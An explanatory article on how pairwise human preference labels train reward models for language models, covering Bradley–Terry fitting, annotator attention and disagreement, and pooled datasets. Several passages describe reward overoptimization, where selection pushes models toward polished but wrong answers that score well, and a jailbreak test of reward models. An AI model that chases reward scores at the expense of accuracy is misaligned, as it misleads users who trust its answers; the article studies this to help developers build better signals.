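# Which qualities of a response pairwise human preference data can encode

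## From a choice between two answers to a reward score

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect large numbers of these picks and train on them. They use the picks in place of a formula for a good answer, which nobody knows how to write. The picks capture some qualities of an answer better than others. A person may prefer an answer for its accuracy, reasoning, politeness or length, but the data usually records only which answer they chose.

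Language models need such a signal because their first stage of training, predicting the next word of text, teaches them what people write but not which of it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. People's choices between answers are a practical way to teach this difference, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

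Researchers first applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a broad range of written instructions and called the result InstructGPT. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, rewards now come from verifiers (a program checks the answer, say against a known solution) and rubrics (a language model scores the answer on a written list of criteria) as well as from human feedback. According to Lambert, even reasoning models that learn mostly from checkable problems still go through a great deal of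 RLHF. Developers therefore have some choice of signal for each quality, and to choose well they need to know which qualities human picks already encode.

### From prompt to pick

The process begins with a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from what customers had typed into an early version of their language model, and they used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and about 15% asked a question.

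Next, a language model generates the responses. Its words are sampled partly at random, so the same prompt yields different text each time. An annotator then picks the better response, and that choice is recorded as the preference label. InstructGPT's annotators were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the winner, but much of this detail isn't used to train the reward model. In early work that Lambert describes, Anthropic's researchers collected ratings on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a choice between A and B for training.

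Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the whole process as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and responses)

Any of the three factors can keep a quality out of the data. If no prompt calls for arithmetic, or if both responses always get the sum right, the labels contain no information about arithmetic, however careful the annotators are. The labels are also relative, because annotators only compare the two responses in front of them, and sometimes both are wrong.

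### Fitting scores to the picks

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single score. They then adjust the model until its scores predict the labels. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating things by paired contests:

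P(A picked over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only their differences. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

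Solving the formula for the score difference gives the log-odds of the pick, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who pick A. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0, so a well-fitted reward model scores A one point above B. If only 57 of 100 pick A, the odds are 1.33 and the gap shrinks to about 0.28. The gap measures how reliably people pick A, not how much better A is. An error that ruins the answer produces only a small gap if few annotators catch it, while a trivial flaw that everybody sees can produce a large one.

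A real dataset seldom has a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across pairs that resemble each other. Training does this by minimising the average of a logistic loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function again. If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two level, the loss is 0.69, and if it has the chosen response one point behind, 1.31. Each training step shifts the scores so as to lower the total, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Truth and safety appear nowhere in the loss. They can affect it only by affecting who wins.

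A reward model never fits people's choices perfectly, partly because people disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of the held-out annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose choices they were trained on.

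Developers can then use the scores without further training through best-of-n selection, in which they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. A penalty for differing from the original model is meant to keep the trained model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

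Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The reward is still there implicitly, because the score in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model.

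### Three senses of "encode"

The claim that preference data "encode" a quality can mean at least three things, which differ considerably in strength. It can mean that the labels carry information about the quality, so that knowing which response won changes the odds on which one has more of it. It can mean that the reward model has learned the quality and scores a response higher for having it. Or it can mean that when developers select or train for high scores, the resulting responses have more of the quality.

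Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One response gives little more than the correct year, 1869. The other is a polished paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps and the opening festivities, but it gives the year as 1896. Suppose also that annotators choose the correct date over an equally polished wrong answer 57% of the time, because a few of them know it or look it up, and that they choose the more polished of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time. The labels then encode accuracy, but if the two effects simply add up in log-odds, polish adds 1.0 and the correct date only 0.28, so the polished wrong answer beats the plain correct one about 67% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

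A reward model can detect polish from the text alone, but it can't distinguish the correct date, 1869, from 1896 without information about the canal. For a model that lacks this information, the 57% is noise, and it learns to score only polish. Because of a similar problem, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from the datasets they studied. Correctness may dominate the labels for such questions, but their method uses text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of responses and are unlikely to capture it. A reward model built on a large language model contains much more factual information than an embedding does, so how often it misses factual errors has to be measured.

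Suppose the reward model does detect whether the date is right, and gives a correct date the full 0.28 points. A developer generates a hundred responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Slightly more polish is enough to make up for a wrong year, and several of the hundred will have it, so selection mostly improves polish. If the language model's most fluent responses are also the ones in which it makes up details, the selected response will be wrong more often than one picked at random.

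Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how scores come apart from quality under this kind of pressure. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As the researchers optimised harder for a small model's score, that score kept climbing, while the large model's score for the same responses first rose and then fell. Under best-of-n selection the large model's score followed the curve

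R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from what the original model would typically produce. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and selection beyond that point does harm.

Careless labeling cannot explain the fall in the large model's score, because every label matched that model's own scores. Ordinary random error cannot explain it either. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the large model's plus well-behaved independent noise, the large model's score would keep rising, only more slowly than the small model's. The small model's errors must therefore be systematic among the responses it scores highest. Because a reward model stood in for the human in this experiment, the result concerns the step from labels to selection and does not show what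 real people put into the labels.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%, even if K isn't a constraint. With M fixed, raising K much past log M brings no further gain and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a reward model (70 billion parameters) as the judge.

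### Five qualities of an answer

Everyday words for the merits of an answer overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them in the same way. These definitions separate five of them.

| Quality | Definition | A response that fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The claims match the world | A sincere answer that repeats a common misconception |
| Logical validity | Each step follows from what came before | A calculation in which two errors cancel and the total comes out right |
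| Safety | The answer does not enable or cause harm | Correct, clear instructions for making a nerve agent |
| Honesty | The speaker says what it believes, with fitting confidence | A lucky guess presented as certain knowledge |
| Usefulness | The answer serves the user's purpose | A true history of income tax, sent to someone who asked for the filing deadline |

A response can reach a correct answer through muddled reasoning, or a wrong one by reasoning validly from a false premise. Lambert's *Lecture 2* draws the same distinction between outcome reward models, which learn from whether the final answer is correct, and process reward models, which learn from labels on the individual steps. Benchmarks often test only one of the two. The mathematics questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, pair one correct response with three incorrect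 ones, so a reward model can pass by recognising right answers without being able to follow a proof.

Unlike the other qualities, honesty depends on the speaker as well as the words, so the same sentence can be honest from one model and dishonest from another. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model but saw no way to compare its output with its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, using how often the model made things up when the prompt contained all the information it needed, and how it did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model's statements are true.

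Whether a response is safe depends on how it is used. Toxic text is harmful coming from a customer-service bot but helpful to someone building a toxicity filter. InstructGPT's annotators at first marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about later use. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violence or denigrated a protected group. Malik and colleagues count complying when the model should as part of safety, whereas under the definitions above, refusing a harmless request is a failure of usefulness.

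An annotator's pick measures usefulness only indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues used annotators' preferences as their main measure of it, but the annotators had not written the prompts and had to infer what the customer wanted. They also had to settle conflicts, for instance when a user asked for something harmful. The researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training labels but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore correctly choose different responses from the same pair, depending on the instructions.

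## What comparisons can reveal, even with unlimited data

If labels cost nothing, a developer could keep collecting them until it knew exactly what share of annotators pick A over B in every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that these shares are all the preference information a set of comparisons holds, whether or not annotators behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For a prompt x and two responses y and z, the share is

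share picking y = P(x, y, z) / (P(x, y, z) + P(x, z, y))

where P(x, y, z) is the frequency with which the data show y beating z on prompt x. A pair that never occurs has no share.

A Bradley–Terry fit turns the share of comparisons in which one response beats another into a score for each response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The match is exact only if each response y can be assigned a number h(y) such that the odds of y beating z equal h(y)/h(z). Developers can guarantee this by drawing all the winners from a good source of text and, independently, all the losers from a bad one. The fitted score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. A perfect fit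 is therefore not evidence that the scores measure quality, because if the good source is more accurate and also uses more bullet points, both traits raise the score.

### The differences a dataset contains

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response annotators pick. For instance, if both responses to every prompt assume secular values, a preference for secular over traditional values isn't measurable.

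Finding the measurable preferences requires no labels. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of each response, subtracted B's embedding from A's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features out of a longer list. This one had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign showed which response had more of it. For each feature, a language model then read five pairs with large values and described the difference, such as "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if these ratings correlated with the feature's values.

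To find the expressed preferences, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A picked) = σ(a + b·z + c·L)

where z is the feature's value, L is the difference in word count and a, b and c are fitted constants. The coefficient b gives the feature's effect on the log-odds between responses of equal length. The length term is optional, but Movva and colleagues found that without it, features that mostly track length show up among the expressed preferences.

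Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets: votes from Arena (a public site where users choose between responses from two anonymous models), Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. For comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the same labels. They scored both on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair that A won gets a higher predicted probability for A than a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The researchers report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

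So a few traits that a person can name account for most of what the reward model had learned about these labels. The rest may be finer distinctions within the same traits, or something that embeddings don't capture. The 67% figure doesn't apply to mathematics, code or plain factual questions, which the researchers left out.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the source of the responses affects what comparisons can reveal. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models at a setting that makes output more random, and the responses differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values. Those responses are similar in style but differ in content, for example in whether they mention the environment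 or give practical steps rather than advice about mindset. More labels on PRISM's pairs would reveal little about people's preferences on the differences found in Community Alignment.

Even a strong expressed preference can be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. The annotators as a group weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even when a user asks about it.

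Some features raise a response's predicted win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. Flippant jokes raise it on Reddit and Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters like an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators dislike it more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. On Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 points, which led the researchers to relabel some of those pairs. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. Developers often pool datasets like these, and a single score for each response then has to average over conflicting preferences.

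All of these effects are correlations, and annotators may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany the feature. Some evidence suggests that the features do reflect people's reasons. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Whether a feature caused the choice matters less for the trained model, since a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the label.

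### Close calls and hidden differences

A quality can vary between the responses and matter a great deal to annotators and still leave the vote near 50–50, because they seldom notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into a formula:

log-odds of picking A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

"Value" here means what the annotator would think of a response after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β stands for attention and is zero when the annotator can't see the difference. The default η covers any influence unrelated to value, such as the order of the responses or a familiar format. Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, a theory in economics in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. In that theory β is the inverse of that effort, so differences that take more work to check get a smaller multiplier.

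Two very different comparisons can produce the same split of votes. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when the responses are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when one is much better but the evidence takes a lot of effort to find. In the Suez Canal example, 57% of annotators chose the correct date, so the log-odds were 0.28. With no default, the correct date is worth only 0.28 points to them if β = 1, but 5.6 points if β = 0.05, in which case most annotators missed the error. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.28 in both cases.

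If β were the same for every pair and there were no defaults, limited attention would only shrink all the gaps by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. When β varies, the log-odds may not fit any set of scores. Xing's test for this adds the log-odds around a loop (A over B, B over C, then C over A). Score differences cancel around a loop, so if the log-odds come from scores, the total must be zero.

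In Xing's example, A has value 2, B has value 1 and C has value 0, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Observed log-odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −⅔ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10/3 ε |

Annotators easily see that B is better than C, as they might if those two responses have the same layout, but they barely register A's advantage over either. A majority still picks the better response in every pair. The loop total is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores can match all three results. For small log-odds and equally common pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit amounts to least squares. With C's score fixed at zero, it chooses scores a and b to minimise

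(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε. The fitted model ranks B above A, although A is the best response and beats B head to head, and more labels would only make this wrong ranking more certain. At ε = 0.4, where A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, Xing finds the same reversal without the approximation.

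A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem, because many sets of values are compatible with the votes. For any values, including ones that put C first, and any attention multipliers, setting each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus β times the value gap reproduces the votes exactly. Ruling out defaults helps a little, since majorities must then favor the better response, but the votes still don't determine the sizes of the gaps. In the three-item example, someone who assumed no defaults could read the correct order from the majorities that the Bradley–Terry fit overrides.

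Even in the easiest case, where a researcher knows β and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Suppose the only question is whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ. To get the answer right with an error rate of at most α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With δ = 1 and a 5% error rate, the bound is 324 labels at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01, and no number of labels is enough at β = 0. Xing points out that statisticians often consider evenly split pairs the most informative to label, which is poor advice when the split comes from inattention. Fewer labels from people with the time or tools to see the difference can be more useful.

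Xing also looked for loops in real votes, using Arena data with language models as the items. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured as a weighted sum of squares. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, loops accounted for 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in about 0.8% of runs. The excess looks real but small, and scores describe these votes well. The excess is also weak evidence about attention, because the votes pool many users and prompts, which can create loops by itself, and because the platform chose which models to pair.

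The absence of loops wouldn't show that the scores reflect value either. If annotators give every response a fixed bonus for its format, the bonuses cancel around a loop just as values do. The scores then fit the votes perfectly but still rank a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one whenever the bonus exceeds the part of the value gap that annotators notice. Xing's theorems apply to the formula, which rational inattention motivates but does not strictly imply. Nobody has shown that annotators follow the formula or measured their β for factual errors or unsafe advice. The theorems do establish that β can't be measured from the votes alone.

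### What a split vote means

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of responses on which annotators split exactly 50–50. Every annotator might be choosing at random, half might always prefer A and the other half B, or all of them might consider the responses tied and pick one only because the form requires it. If each label is a single anonymous pick, these three situations produce identical data, so no statistical method can tell them apart. But a developer would want to average out random noise, might offer each camp its own version of the model, and should probably ask a better question if annotators consider the responses tied.

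One way to separate them is to ask the same person about the same pair twice. Code a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1. The product of two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. For two different people the average product is μ², where μ is the average pick. For one person asked twice it is μ² + τ, where τ is the variance between people in how they lean. Subtracting gives

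disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

Suppose two people disagree 50% of the time, and the same person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the 30-point difference, or 0.6. A τ of 0 means everyone leans the same way, and a τ of 1 means people split into two equal groups with opposite preferences and never change their answers.

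Several populations fit this result. Two equal camps could each pick their favourite about 89% of the time, or 60% of people could have fixed and evenly divided opinions while the other 40% pick at random. Repeats don't show whether the random pickers are careless or consider the responses tied. If annotators can abstain or declare a tie, the share who do so directly measures how many consider the responses tied. Repeats and abstentions together recover the average lean, the persistent disagreement and the share of hidden ties.

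The proof requires a person's second answer to be independent of the first, given that person's stable leanings. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will make the persistent disagreement look larger than it is. The model also assumes that people forced to break a tie choose each side equally often. If they favour the longer response instead, ties will look like a preference for length. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data built to satisfy these assumptions.

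Annotators can persistently disagree because they read the instructions differently, not only because their values differ. On a factual question, half of them may know the answer while the other half share a misconception. Repeating the comparison would show that the split is stable, but not which half is right.

### Pooling people and instructions

Leanings of this kind are an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, instructions and mood. When developers pool datasets, the origin of each label becomes hidden context too, unless they record it and give it to the model.

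A reward model has to combine all these contexts into one score for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. This ranking arises because, at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score means more predicted wins, so the response that wins more must have the higher score. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so B ranks first.

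A Borda count can differ sharply from an average of how much people benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. The average value is +1.2, but 80% of the votes go against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers don't argue that averages are always better. An average gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which can be dangerous. With a Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

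Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which the Borda ranking and the ranking by average value agree: hidden context must affect people's opinions of every response independently and in the same way, as random error would. The condition fails when people agree about one response and are deeply divided about another. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their theorems assume that the model can assign any score to each response and, for the Borda result, that pairs are drawn uniformly at random. A real reward model is trained on a tiny fraction of possible responses and must generalize to the rest, so the Borda count describes its training target but not exactly what it learns.

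HH-RLHF is a real example. Annotators labelled half of its comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them gets no information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the harmless one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. However, the harmlessness model did no better than chance at predicting which of two ordinary answers people found more helpful.

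They then trained models that output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. From these they calculated r², the share of variation in value that the response's text accounts for. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. A developer can therefore take a low r² as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, although it doesn't identify what.

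A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, and therefore on which responses the developer happened to generate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

| Response | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
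| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the second response ranks above the first, in line with the averages. At 4%, their order reverses, although no user has changed their mind. The vote between them is nearly even, so a small change in the sample is enough to reverse it. Shirali and colleagues got a similar reversal in the top answer by changing the mix of alternatives in data from a real opinion survey, in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car.

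Shirali and colleagues confirm that anonymous labels can't reveal the average value across types of user. They also find that a developer can partly correct for the differences between people if the data link each label to just one other by the same person.

Pairwise comparisons also lose information about which tastes go together. Suppose two of three responses are terse, the third is detailed, and every pair splits 50–50. People who like one terse response might nearly always like the other, or the two tastes might be unrelated. Asking people to pick the best of all three can distinguish these cases. If the three tastes are independent and equally variable, each response wins about a third of the time. If each person likes the two terse responses almost equally, the detailed one wins about half the time and the terse ones take about a quarter each. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*,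 Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that, when the values people place on responses follow a joint normal distribution across the population, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise results, but best-of-three choices determine the pattern, up to an arbitrary zero point and scale.

The practical benefit is uncertain. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their method on preferences about sushi, jokes and films, predicting a person's choice between two items from how they had ranked four others. On the sushi data, the only dataset in which everyone had ranked every item (about ten kinds), their method reached 68% accuracy with best-of-three data, compared with about 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On the film data the two were about equal. They didn't test chatbot responses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several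 responses at once, so their rankings contained this kind of information, but a loss computed on separate pairs doesn't use it.

### How often a response wins and by how much

A win count can mislead even when people agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume a single correct measure of value, an annotator who never makes a mistake, and as many comparisons as the developer wants. They treat a language model as a set of strategies for answering, learned in its first stage of training, and later training as learning which strategy to use for which question. Win counts can mislead here because the model has a limited ability to tell in advance which strategy a question needs. The following numbers fit one of their examples.

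| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If the model must use one strategy for all three questions, it should be cautious, even though the cautious answer is never the best answer to any single question. The cautious strategy loses narrowly and wins by a wide margin, but the labels record only which answer won. The direct strategy wins four of its six comparisons and the cautious strategy wins three, so a model trained on these labels learns to be direct.

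Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any training method that uses only comparisons. For any pretrained model with m strategies, there is some measure of value on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable result by a factor on the order of √m. The theorem covers only the worst case, not how often real objectives come close to it.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from how consistently people pick the winner, which works only if consistency depends on the size of the gap in a known way. Zhao and colleagues show that this inference fails under an equally natural rule, where people pick A over B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)) and u is an answer's value. If one question's answers are worth 0.01 and 0.02 and another's are worth 0.5 and 1, both pairs then produce the same split of votes, so the labels no longer show which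 question matters more. Under this rule, the possible shortfall grows to the order of m.

As a realistic case, Zhao and colleagues point to backtracking, where a model stops partway through a problem, reconsiders a step and tries again. Backtracking adds unnecessary length on easy problems but leads to the correct answer on some hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they chose two correct responses, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model acting as the annotator, preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A simulated annotator is limited evidence about people. The preference is reasonable for a reader comparing two correct answers, and it does harm only on other questions, where the model needs to backtrack but has learned not to.

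A small amount of information about size can remove much of the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which on the order of log² m numerical scores are enough to keep the shortfall below a fixed factor, however large m is. Annotators could supply this information by flagging especially bad responses, or developers could train on the strength ratings that some already collect but don't use in training. Such ratings would help with the cautious strategy in the table, because its narrow losses would count for less than its large win. They would help little with a hidden error, because an annotator who misses the error can't account for it in the rating.

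## What annotators notice, know and have time to check

How often annotators miss an error depends largely on how hard it is to find. They can see at a glance that an answer is long, friendly or full of bullet points, but they have to know a date or look it up to see that it is wrong, and they may have to run a program to see that it crashes.

Checking can take much longer than reading. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They checked about 25 an hour, so an answer with ten factual sentences would take about 24 minutes. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the work of 44 occupations, professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work from their own field, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

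### An illustrative model of missed errors

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what missed errors do to the labels. An annotator compares a correct answer with a wrong one. With probability d, the annotator catches the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the annotator goes by style, which favours the correct answer with probability s. So

P(correct answer wins) = d + (1 − d)s

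If annotators notice the error 30% of the time (d = 0.3) and choose the correct answer 40% of the time when they miss it (s = 0.4), the correct answer wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit then scores it 0.32 points higher. The labels encode accuracy even though annotators usually miss the error and style slightly favors the incorrect answer.

If style always favours the wrong answer, so that s = 0, the correct answer wins only 30% of the time and the fitted gap becomes −0.85. The annotators are as careful as before, but a reward model trained on their labels now scores the wrong answer higher. With d = 0.3, the majority favours the wrong answer when s falls below about 0.29. In general, the threshold is s = (0.5 − d)/(1 − d), so style can produce a majority for the wrong answer only when annotators catch fewer than half of the errors.

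Best-of-n selection can push s towards zero, because some of the responses it picks are polished but wrong. When an annotator compares one of these with an ordinary correct answer, the wrong one nearly always has the better style. Annotators who preferred the accurate answer among ordinary responses can therefore prefer the inaccurate one when it has been selected for polish, and the developer could not detect this from the earlier labels.

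When annotators pick the wrong answer more often than the correct one, adding independent votes makes the majority less accurate. If three annotators vote independently and each picks the correct answer 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time, but if each picks it 30% of the time, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

The model is crude because it assumes that everyone who catches an error votes against it and that nobody mistakes a correct statement for an error. In real data, d also varies from one error to the next.

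### Missing knowledge and missing time

An annotator may catch an error by already knowing the answer or by checking it. If k is the chance of knowing, t the chance that someone who doesn't know tries to check, and f the chance that the check succeeds, then

d = k + (1 − k) × t × f

An annotator might have a 0.1 chance of knowing when the Suez Canal opened (k), a 0.25 chance of looking it up if they don't know (t), and a 0.9 chance of finding the right date if they look (f). Their chance of detecting a wrong date (d) is then about 0.30. Paying annotators enough to check every time would raise t to 1 and d to 0.91. For a question about quantum chemistry, k and f may both be near zero for most people, so extra time would help little and the developer would need different annotators or better tools.

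*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough picture of both problems. The study put 1,886 questions from nine test sets to more than 420 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. None took part as an expert. Five of the test sets show the range.

| Test set | What it asks for | One person correct | Majority correct |
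|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short facts | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| FACTS Search | Facts to search for, sometimes in several steps | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| QuALITY (hard questions) | Close reading of a long text | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist knowledge from many fields | 9.5% | 12.5% |

QuALITY questions can be answered from the text alone, so most of the failures there probably come from limited time and effort. On GPQA Diamond, guessing among the four options would get 25% right, and few people could get the rest right by working longer. These participants answered questions, whereas annotators judge someone else's answers, which can be easier. The order of difficulty probably applies to annotators better than the percentages do.

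### Crowd workers and experts

Lay people often fail to notice that medical advice is inaccurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants gave average trust ratings of 3.85 to doctors' answers, 4.26 to accurate AI answers and 4.06 to inaccurate AI answers. Only the ratings for accurate AI answers differed significantly from those for doctors' answers, so a reader choosing by trust would have no reason to prefer a doctor's answer to an inaccurate one from an AI. In *But it sounded confident*, participants were sceptical of a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice in some scenarios but often agreed with it in others.

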